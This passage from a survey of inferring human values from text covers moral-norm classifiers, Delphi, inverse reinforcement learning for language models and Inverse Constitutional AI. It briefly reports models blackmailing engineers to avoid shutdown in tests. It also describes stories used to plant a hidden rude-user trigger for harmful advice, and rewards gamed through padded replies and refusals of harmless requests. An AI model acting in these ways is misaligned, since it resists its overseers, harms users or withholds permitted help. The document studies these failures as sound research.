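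| Source of sentences | Same answer every time | BERT, no training on norms | Trained on the strip | Trained on the strip and this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 51% | 61.4% | 90.8% | – |
| *Plotto* | 74% | 52.9% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 62% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 87.4% |

The second column suggests that the strip-trained model carries over to unrelated stories less well than Frazier and colleagues imply when they call it a strong prior. Training on the strip improved BERT's labels a good deal, but only to about the level of a program that ignores the sentence. Most of the useful accuracy came from a few hundred labelled sentences of the new kind.

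For their tests, Frazier and colleagues took the 1,462 plot points in *Plotto* and removed the overtly racist or misogynistic ones, which left 900. They then discarded those on which more than one of five workers dissented, which left 555. The scores therefore cover only cases where people largely agreed. A program reading a whole library would also come across the 562 racist or misogynistic plot points, and nothing in the text marks them as bad examples. Frazier and colleagues had to make that judgement themselves. They also warn that anyone could swap the two labels and train a model that prefers Goofus, which is the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour.

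It is easier to tell that an act is wrong than to say why. In a follow-up, *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) had online workers name the social principle at stake in each comic, then grouped the answers into 13 principles such as politeness, patience and cleanliness. A text-only model picked the right principle 32% of the time, and people did so 14% of the time. The comparison is rough because the people judged only one comic for each principle, but they evidently found it hard to say which principle Goofus was breaking.

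### Rewarding programs for acceptable behaviour

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to help train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 continued a story with one sentence, the classifier labelled the sentence, and training added a penalty if the label was non-normative. They kept the ordinary loss for predicting words so that the text would stay coherent.

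Online workers judged sentences from before and after this training. The share they called non-normative fell from 58% to 23% for stories about everyday life, from 73% to 53% for *Plotto* and from 27% to 18% for science fiction. The first two figures are based on about 50 sentences each. The classifier trained on the comic strip transferred poorly to the everyday stories, although their subject matter seems closest to the strip's, so Peng and colleagues had to collect new labels and train another classifier. They also compared norm and sentiment labels for 600 sentences and found that the two conflicted in 47% of them, so a program can't simply treat cheerful sentences as reports of good conduct.

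The classifier evaluates one sentence at a time, which Peng and colleagues name as a limitation. For example, "He opened the letter" seems harmless on its own, but not if the previous sentence shows that the letter belonged to someone else.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses the classifier trained on the strips to guide agents in small text-based games. The simplest method multiplies the task reward by the classifier's confidence that the action is acceptable. A second method multiplies the task reward by the confidence that the action is acceptable minus the confidence that it is not. A third, called *policy shaping*, leaves the task reward unchanged and uses this difference to re-rank the available actions at each step.

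In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The quick way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers, and the slow way is to ask the informant politely and talk the robbers into surrendering. An agent trained on the task alone learned the quick way. The two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the slow way, and every agent still earned the full reward for the task.

In another game, a post office clerk earns rewards for stamping forms and loses the chance of one whenever it stops to help a customer. The agents with multiplied rewards hardly helped anyone, because helping earns no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. The agent with policy shaping helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score. The classifier can't determine whether the extra help justified the lower score, because it labels each act separately and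 doesn't measure how much a customer's problem matters compared with a form.

The classifier's output also depended on how the actions were worded. Al Nahian and colleagues had online workers describe each action and kept three descriptions per action. With one of the three sets, the classifier mislabelled some of the superhero's actions, and the agent mixed polite and violent methods. Averaged over the descriptions, the classifier scored making fun of others as more acceptable (0.324) than unacceptable (0.202), and walking south as more unacceptable (0.365) than acceptable (0.279).

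### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put Delphi, a much larger system of this kind, online. Visitors to its website could describe any situation and receive a verdict such as "it's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, explains how the system works. Jiang and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model that other researchers had already trained on common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank.

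The judgements came from four older datasets, for which mostly white, educated American online workers had rated everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues expanded the datasets by rewriting judgements. For instance, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". There are therefore fewer than 1.7 million separate human opinions.

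The Delphi paper traces its approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's moral principles by collecting their judgements on many cases and looking for patterns. Delphi captures some of the ways context matters. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

On judgements kept out of training, Delphi matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched them 79.5% of the time, and the older GPT-3 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training isn't enough and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But a few examples can't have taught GPT-3 much about morality. They probably showed it how the dataset's verdicts are worded and sorted, which Delphi had learned in training. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth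 of the training data.

Visitors to the website soon found verdicts that were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide. According to an article for the Carnegie Council, a non-profit ethics organisation, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and later visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

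In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that better answers would not solve the problem. Part of their criticism is that the short descriptions in the data leave out context and can be ambiguous. An early version of Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger", but it is unclear whether the cheeseburger in the first phrase is the weapon or the victim's food. Some verdicts also aren't moral judgements, such as Delphi's reply of "it's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", which is health advice.

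Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi turns a description of what some people think into a prescription. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has an actual weight. They deny that moral questions work this way, and note that in parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views of Roma people. Averaging also removes the disagreement through which societies change their minds, as they did about slavery. If a machine acts on such a verdict, the person affected has nobody to argue with, because no individual crowdworker holds the combined view.

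Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi only predicts the judgements of its American participants and isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. This is a fair description of the model, but they also report that Delphi has steered agents in text games away from harmful actions and made dialogue systems safer. In those uses, its predictions of what some workers would say serve as rules for what a program may do.

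The journal version tests for bias by inserting 213 descriptions of people into 38 statements of human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases, and in 6.1% when the description concerned wealth or class. When the statements contained "should", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. This suggests that some of Delphi's denials were predictions about how the world is. A simple verdict doesn't distinguish these from opinions about how the world ought to be.

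Rawls later argued that principles must also correct people's judgements, and Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. They retrained Delphi on 200,000 extra answers, mostly to visitors' questions about identity, which roughly halved the denials. They also built a version that combines Delphi's verdicts on parts of a situation with ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and picks the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7% better on provocative questions from the website, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. In both cases, people decided which of the crowd's judgements needed correcting.

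### Norms in general-purpose models

Language models can now predict many norms without a labelled dataset. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios that combine an everyday behaviour with a place, such as laughing at a job interview. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked several models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation and were closer to the averages than any of the 555 people's own ratings. In a second study in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

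The models predicted the average rating for each scenario, while the people gave their own ratings. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the typical standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings varied by about 2 points around the average. Someone who gave an honest opinion would therefore miss the average by roughly 1.6 points. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is itself an estimate of a shared standard. Even so, the result shows that models are very good at predicting a consensus, which is a different skill from judging well.

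The models also made similar mistakes, so asking several of them would not remove the errors. People rated reading in church 6.43, perhaps because they pictured a prayer book, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used stories as training material in *Teaching Claude Why*, which investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines. They had a model write stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them written to be about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Frazier and colleagues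 used stories to find out what people value, whereas Kutasov and colleagues chose the values first and then produced stories to convey them.

Stories can also teach models things that nobody intended. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of these, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In later conversations about unrelated topics, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user turned rude and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so 0.9% of the time with rude users. In another experiment, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hinted through body language that they disliked them. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although no character had mentioned the dislike.

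Another experiment tested which characters a model learns from. The researchers mixed stories about helpful characters, who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, with stories about dismissive characters, who talk about crows. The trained model mostly talked about bees, but when prompted to be unhelpful, it learned more from the dismissive characters. Unlike *Goofus & Gallant*, where the editors decided which character to imitate, these stories had no such labels, and the model learned more from the characters who resembled the role it was playing. An AI assistant might therefore learn more from a friendly, obliging swindler in a novel than from an obvious villain.

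## Recovering a reward function from written examples

IRL can produce a reward function from text if writing is treated as behaviour, with the writer as the agent and the text as a record of the writer's choices in order. People could inspect this function or apply it to new text. Training a language model on stories or moral judgements changes what the model writes, but it doesn't produce such a function.

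### Writing as a decision process

In an example from *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), the words "The color of the sky" are a state. The action of adding "is" leads to a longer state, where the next action might be adding "blue". Language models add one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.

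This removes one obstacle to Russell's proposal, that novels and newspapers don't label states and actions, because the text itself supplies both. The transitions are also deterministic, since adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. Each action therefore has only one outcome, unlike taking the bus that goes to the park only half the time, so reward can't be shifted between possible outcomes, although potential shaping is still possible.

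But the result is a reward function for writing. For the newspaper sentence about the post office clerk, it would score the reporter's word choices. Working out what the clerk or the reporter values takes a further inference.

The action can also be a whole reply. The state is then a prompt, such as a question, and the agent makes one choice and receives one reward. Sun and van der Schaar point out that people usually judge complete replies, and partial replies are hard to judge. Suppose someone asks what to do with a lost wallet and the reply begins with "Keep". A reader can't judge that word without knowing if "the cash" or "it somewhere safe" comes next.

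### Why prediction alone gives a trivial reward

Hao, Liu and Mou prove in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) that the ordinary way of training a language model is a form of IRL. They assume that the writer is noisily rational and chooses each word with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward expected after choosing that word. Since each word leads to the next state with certainty, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Finding the Q values that make a corpus most probable is therefore the same calculation as training a model to predict the corpus.

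A trained model computes a raw score for every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Hao and colleagues treat these scores as the Q values and work backwards to a reward:

reward of a word = its score − the highest score of any word that could follow it

Raising all the scores in one state by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the rewards. This change in the rewards is potential shaping with a discount factor of 1. If every state has a value of zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward for a word is the logarithm of its probability.

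This reward is weak evidence about values. Suppose a model trained on newspapers gives "returned the wallet" nine times the probability of "kept the wallet" after the words "The clerk". The reward for returning the wallet is then higher by log 9, or about 2.2. Part of that difference would come from which clerks newspapers write about.

The same procedure would work equally well on a collection of fraudulent letters, producing a reward for writing fraudulent letters. This is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, in which a person wants exactly what they do. An agent that is noisily rational about this reward writes just as the model does. An agent that maximises it chooses the most probable text, and because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, each additional word lowers its total reward or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

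The reward still has practical uses. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's T5 model on about 60,000 everyday exchanges, then trained it further by having it reply to a million film subtitles and scoring the replies with a reward derived from the fine-tuning. Its score on a standard measure of overlap with human replies rose from 8.96 to 11.02. The reward made the model better at writing like its examples, but the reward contained no information about whether those examples were good.

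Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how little such a reward reveals. They fine-tuned models on example summaries, translations and solutions to school maths problems. One set of models learned only to predict the examples. For the other, they added a second term to the training loss:

loss for a word = −log π(a | s) + λ × [log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²

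The expression in square brackets is the reward in Cao and colleagues' formula, up to a scale factor. It connects each word's probability with the value of the text before and after it, so training accounts for what a word leads to. If λ is zero, only ordinary prediction remains. Training for the IRL models also included some of their own attempts alongside the examples.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then checked whether texts with higher total rewards were also better by each task's usual standards. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

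| Task | Standard of quality | Prediction only | With the IRL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Overlap with a reference summary | −0.05 to −0.04 | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| Translation | Overlap with a reference translation | −0.05 to −0.01 | 0.43 |
| School maths | Correct final answer | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.17 |

Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the models' own attempts were important for getting consistent correlations. The attempts provide examples of text that falls short of what people wrote, which the human examples alone can't do. The correlations for summaries and translations need cautious interpretation, since both standards reward similarity to a reference text and the models had trained on similar texts. The correlation was weakest for maths, which has a more independent standard. They suggest that this is because only the final number counts, so most of the words in a solution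 don't affect its mark.

### The log ratio

A more informative reward compares the writer with a baseline. Suppose a writer has certain habits, described by a baseline model's probabilities P₀, and departs from them in favour of replies with a higher reward R. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is then

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. This is noisy rationality with a starting point other than indifference. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

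R(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + log Z(x)

The reward for a reply is therefore the logarithm of the writer's probability of giving it divided by the baseline's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula because it describes a common way of training chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The policy that best balances the reward against this penalty has the form above, apart from a scale factor set by the penalty's strength.

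Suppose someone asks what to do with a lost wallet, and three kinds of reply are possible. The table compares one group of demonstrators with two possible baselines.

| Advice | Demonstrators | Log-probability | Baseline A | Log ratio to A | Baseline B | Log ratio to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand it in | 60% | −0.51 | 60% | 0 | 40% | 0.41 |
| Post it to the owner | 35% | −1.05 | 10% | 1.25 | 50% | −0.36 |
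| Keep the cash | 5% | −3.00 | 30% | −1.79 | 10% | −0.69 |

Log-probability ranks handing the wallet in first because that is the most common advice. The demonstrators are no more likely than baseline A to recommend handing it in, but they recommend posting it 3.5 times as often, so posting it has the highest reward. Relative to baseline B, handing it in ranks first again, even though the demonstrators' behaviour is the same.

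The log ratio therefore measures what the demonstrators want only if the baseline describes how they would write without any preferences, which nobody can observe. A language model trained on human writing already reflects many human preferences, so using it as the baseline leaves out any preferences it shares with the demonstrators. If the model is already as likely as the demonstrators to write text that helps the owner, the inferred reward won't reflect their concern for the owner.

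The term log Z(x) adds the same amount to every reply to a given prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove that this amount is the only ambiguity left when a learner compares replies in this way. The comparisons can determine how the three pieces of advice rank, but not whether good advice about a wallet matters more or less than good advice about a fever.

To compute the ratio, a learner would seem to need the probability that a person would write a particular reply, which nobody can look up. A classifier gets around this. If it trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and baseline replies, its ideal confidence D that a reply is a demonstration is P / (P + P₀). Then

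log D − log(1 − D) = log (P / P₀)

With baseline A, an ideal classifier would be 78% confident that advice to post the wallet came from a demonstrator, and log(0.78 / 0.22) is again about 1.25.

Sun and van der Schaar identify a serious weakness of this approach. The demonstrations often come from a different author than the model being trained, so the classifier may learn to recognise that author. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, and the models they wanted to improve were much smaller. A classifier could tell the two apart by GPT-4's verbs or formatting, whether or not a reply was helpful, and a model rewarded by it would learn to sound like GPT-4.

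Their solution is to fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the model's replies after fine-tuning from those before. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so most differences between them should be due to the demonstrations. But the reward can include only what the small model learned from the demonstrations.

Sun and van der Schaar tested the reward by having the fine-tuned model write several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected replies beat the model's ordinary replies 93% of the time and lost 3% on prompts about helpfulness. On prompts about harmlessness, they won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Selection by a reward model trained on comparisons between replies did about as well overall. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so part of the success may come from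 GPT-4 preferring its own style.

### PARED: a reward made from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, address the same weakness differently. Their method, PARED, gives the classifier eight numbers for each reply instead of the full text. Two are scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, assigned by another language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. Five are the proportions of the reply that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical program finds by grouping words that tend to appear together. The last is the reply's length.

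The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature, each feature's square and each product of two features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a confidence D between 0 and 1. PARED uses log D as the reward instead of the log ratio, but both rise with D, so they rank replies in the same order. Anyone can read the weights, but those for the five topics are harder to interpret because the topics have numbers instead of names.

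The 4,000 demonstrations answer 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience has its own classifier. The reward can then be used to pick the best of several replies, or to train a model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. During training, PARED keeps refitting the classifier on the model's latest replies, because a classifier trained only on early replies may reward differences that no longer exist.

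Wiliński and colleagues first tested whether the classifiers could distinguish new demonstrations from replies by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen demonstration higher than a randomly chosen reply, was 0.833 for the adult classifier and 0.910 for the child one. Guessing would give 0.5.

Using the scores to pick replies worked less well. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the highest-scoring one against another chosen at random. Leaving out ties, the selected reply won 58.2% of the time (95% interval 54.4% to 61.9%). For adults alone it won 54.1% of the time, which is consistent with no benefit. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 replies were too similar for selection to help much. They also point out that telling two sources apart is a different task from ranking replies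 by the same model.

A further test suggests that the classifiers partly recognise which model wrote the text. For both audiences together, Wiliński and colleagues found an AUC of 0.875 when they compared the demonstrations with replies from gpt-oss-20b, but 0.676 when they compared them with replies that the demonstrations' own model wrote under neutral instructions. Limiting a classifier to eight features therefore doesn't prevent the problem that Sun and van der Schaar described, because length, topics and even helpfulness vary from one model to another.

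Reinforcement learning gave better results. The table shows how often, excluding ties, the judge preferred a trained version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to the original.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | – |
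| Fine-tuning, then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% | – |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward function. Applying PARED after plain fine-tuning gave better results than fine-tuning alone, so the demonstrations contained useful information that the model had not learned by copying them. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED was ahead by about 7 points whether or not fine-tuning came first, although each of these figures has a margin of error of about 4 points.

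The last row is the most relevant to inferring values. The researchers wrote its reward by hand, giving equal weight to two of the eight features. PARED beat it by 12 points, which suggests that the classifier learned a better way of combining the features from the demonstrations. But with a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the hand-written reward won 75.9% of comparisons after fine-tuning, while PARED's inferred reward won 61.8%.

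It is also unclear whether PARED improves a model by making it more like the demonstrators. During PARED training, the fine-tuned Qwen model's combined distance from the demonstrations across the eight features rose from 0.008 to 0.024, even as the judge came to prefer its replies. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the judge's preference for a certain style or length.

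OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote those for a test on another dataset, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans. Wiliński and colleagues list the lack of human demonstrations among their limitations. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to aim for helpfulness and safety, with safety as the highest priority for children, and two of PARED's features score helpfulness and safety. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can detect traces of values that researchers wrote into a prompt, using features they chose to match those values. Human writers have no such prompt, so a learner would have to discover which features matter. PARED can't do this because it ignores any behaviour that its features don't capture.

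### How the length feature went wrong

In another experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifiers once, froze them, and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on the resulting reward. Length had a positive weight in both classifiers, 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children. The model over-optimised the reward, and its average reply grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

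By the end, the frozen classifiers usually scored the model's replies as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations. Their AUC had fallen to 0.076, where chance is 0.5. But the judge preferred the model to the original Qwen 58.1% of the time, down from 79.0% before this training.

The classifiers had learned from ordinary replies that longer ones were more likely to be demonstrations, and they applied this rule even to lengths at which it no longer held. Refitting corrected this by adding the model's long replies to the training data. Length then stopped being a sign of a demonstration, and the average reply stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked. Without this feature, models trained with frozen and refitted classifiers won 83.7% and 84.6% of comparisons with the original model.

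A reward function makes this kind of error in a new environment, and here the model created that environment itself by writing replies unlike any in the data. The readable weights made the cause easy to find. But refitting works by continually comparing the model with the demonstrations, which pulls the model back towards them. A reward function that is safe only under such correction doesn't yet capture what the demonstrators want in a form that a machine could use elsewhere.

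### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

Researchers can test a recovery method by training a language model on a reward they chose, then trying to recover that reward from the model's writing. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small models they had trained to avoid toxic language. They paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from its original version, then looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher, with an extra penalty when it scored the toxic text higher instead.

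The recovered rewards classified new sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. They also worked for training. The smaller model produced toxic text in 12.4% of cases at the start, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy fell to 50% for the smaller model, and training on the recovered reward raised toxicity to 16.5%. This is a reasonable result for IRL, since a model that never learned to pursue a goal gives little evidence of it. A more serious limitation is that Joselowitz and colleagues chose the pairs by toxicity, which already revealed what the reward was about. A learner with an ordinary sample of the two models' writing would have to find that out.

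Joselowitz and colleagues' learning procedure produced 60 reward functions, one after each pass through the data. Eight of them classified toxicity about equally well but assigned different amounts of reward. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded polite text. The researchers regard this variation as a strength because it could represent the variety of human preferences. But all 60 functions came from a model trained on a single reward, so they vary because more than one function fits the data, and the variation can't represent differences between people.

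Beigi and colleagues recover rewards from models of a more useful size without sorting the replies in advance. For each prompt, they take one reply from the trained model and four from the baseline, and a neural network learns to pick out the trained model's reply:

P(reply i came from the trained model) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / sum of exp(R(x, yⱼ)) over all five replies

The baseline probabilities and Z(x) cancel out of this formula, so nobody has to calculate them. The four baseline replies also serve as the list of alternatives a choice model needs, which a newspaper doesn't include.

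They tested this with five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on which of two replies was better 84% to 88% of the time. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. A judge preferred these to the originals in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two were almost indistinguishable. The method needed a lot of data. The correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 sets of replies and levelled off at 0.89 with 50,000.

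These are the best results so far for recovering a reward from text, but the conditions were ideal. The model was trained by the procedure the formula describes, maximising a reward with a penalty for departing from a baseline language model, and Beigi and colleagues had that exact baseline. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they knew the planner. People didn't learn to write by this procedure.

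The recovered rewards also contained the original rewards' flaws. A chatbot can raise its score without improving its replies, for instance by padding them or refusing harmless requests. Beigi and colleagues used a second network to break the recovered reward into thousands of simpler features and found 22 associated with padding, including repetition and unnecessary caveats. After they penalised the features linked to excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. The recovered reward alone did not distinguish flaws from intended goals, so they needed between 100 and 500 examples that someone had already marked as flawed to identify the features.

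### From chosen examples to a whole corpus

All these methods start with examples that someone selected. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote their replies under instructions to be helpful and harmless, and Joselowitz and colleagues picked non-toxic sentences. The learner therefore assumes that the examples are better than the alternatives. This is a normative assumption, and it may not hold for the texts in Russell's library.

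In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) applied the classifier method to ordinary human writing. They trained language models on fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, then trained classifiers to distinguish real passages from the models' continuations. The classifiers could do this reliably when they had access to the language model's training text. Bakhtin and colleagues then used the classifier's score to correct the model's probabilities, as R does in the log-ratio formula. The corrected model predicted text more accurately, and human readers preferred its writing.

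The score measures how much a passage resembles human writing of any kind found in the corpus. A swindler's letter in a novel counts as human writing just as an honest clerk's does. As the language model gets better at predicting the corpus, the difference between its text and human text shrinks, and a perfect predictor would leave a reward of zero for every text. With an unselected corpus, the method therefore recovers a description of the model's remaining errors. Today's models make far fewer errors than those of 2020, so the method can recover less from them.

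Mixing writers with opposing values can also hide those values. Suppose half the writers in a corpus recommend returning lost wallets 80% of the time, the other half recommend it 20% of the time, and the baseline recommends it 50% of the time. Taken separately, the first group would give a positive reward for returning wallets and the second a negative one. Together they recommend it 50% of the time, so the log ratio is zero, just as it would be if none of the writers cared.

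A researcher could avoid an empty result by comparing one part of the corpus with the rest, such as advice columns with all other newspaper writing. The ratio would then be higher for text that shares whatever sets the columnists apart. Some of that might be their judgement of what people should do, but much of it would be their subjects and tone. Restricting the comparison to a few features, as PARED does, would reduce the influence of subject and tone, but the researcher would have to decide beforehand what to look for. In either case, the researcher chooses whose judgement to learn by choosing which part of the corpus to compare with the rest.

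Wulfmeier and colleagues expect that their methods could eventually extend to pretraining data, but they note that such data represent preferred behaviour less well than selected examples do. They suggest that these data could, for example, replace the model's own attempts during training. The learner would still need selected examples of better writing to compare with this ordinary writing.

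## Stating inferred values as written principles

A numerical reward learned from text can rank two replies, but most people could not tell from it why one ranks higher. A language model can instead write the values it infers as sentences, such as "select the more polite output", which people can dispute without knowing any mathematics.

### From choices to a list of principles

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, begins with a written list of principles, the constitution. A language model uses the list to judge replies, and those judgements help to train a model. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start from pairs of texts, usually two replies to the same question, and a record of which one somebody preferred. Five steps turn these choices into a constitution:

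1. **Generate.** A language model sees a pair and the person's choice, and proposes short rules that might explain it. Findeis and colleagues use two prompts, one of which asks for bad qualities, because a single prompt rarely produced enough variety.
2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each rule into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a program groups the rules whose numbers are similar.
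3. **Remove duplicates.** The program picks one rule at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. **Test.** The language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and answers that the rule favours the first text, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The program drops rules that are wrong more often than right, and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

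The aim is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(the original choices, the choices model M makes after reading c)

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, so random guessing scores 50%. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the constitution replaces the reward function and the language model M replaces the planner. M fits the planner's role imperfectly because its training already biases its choices, and it can often predict a person's choice without any principles. The table therefore shows its agreement with and without them.

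| Preferences to explain | Model alone | Model with inferred principles |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Invented: truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| People's choices between chatbot replies | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo made the choices in the first three rows, on the same 30 pairs that the principles came from. GPT-4o made them in the last two, on 65 new pairs. The principles helped a lot when the preferences were unusual. On ordinary human choices, GPT-4o did slightly better without them, presumably because five sentences leave out much of what it had already learned about people's tastes. Reversing every choice GPT-4o made on its own would have scored 72.3%, which is higher than the last row, so the principles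 were less useful there than knowing only that the preferences were reversed.

Findeis and colleagues also inferred principles for two individual visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. GPT-4o matched 10 of one visitor's 12 choices on its own and about 11 when given that visitor's principles. A gain of one choice, on the same data that produced the principles, is very weak evidence of a personal value. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) takes a related approach, using a language model to describe someone's values from examples of their ratings. It reports that these descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and held more of it than demographic details did.

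Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, traced part of the weakness of Inverse Constitutional AI to its first step, where a rule based on one pair may apply to nothing else. One candidate rule in their test runs was about Sahawiq, a hot sauce: "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq". They changed the prompt to ask for more general rules, and in the third step they chose the rule closest to the centre of each group instead of picking one at random. A second version also groups similar pairs beforehand, so the model writes rules from three pairs at once. The table compares the original method with the better of the two new versions, and with a constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs.

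| Test data | Irrelevant principles | Original method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that GPT-4o rewrote to follow known principles | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Replies with clearly different quality ratings | 46.95% | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary choices of the less harmful reply | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.75% |

On the ordinary choices, the improvement is half a pair in 500, and the inferred principles beat the irrelevant ones by only about four points. Henneking and Beger say the replies in this dataset differ so subtly that people also struggle to guess which one somebody preferred. Information about the strength of a preference helped more. When they added the quality ratings to the prompt, the accuracy of the simpler of their two versions rose from 73.8% to 76.8% on the rated replies.

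### Principles that fit without being reasons

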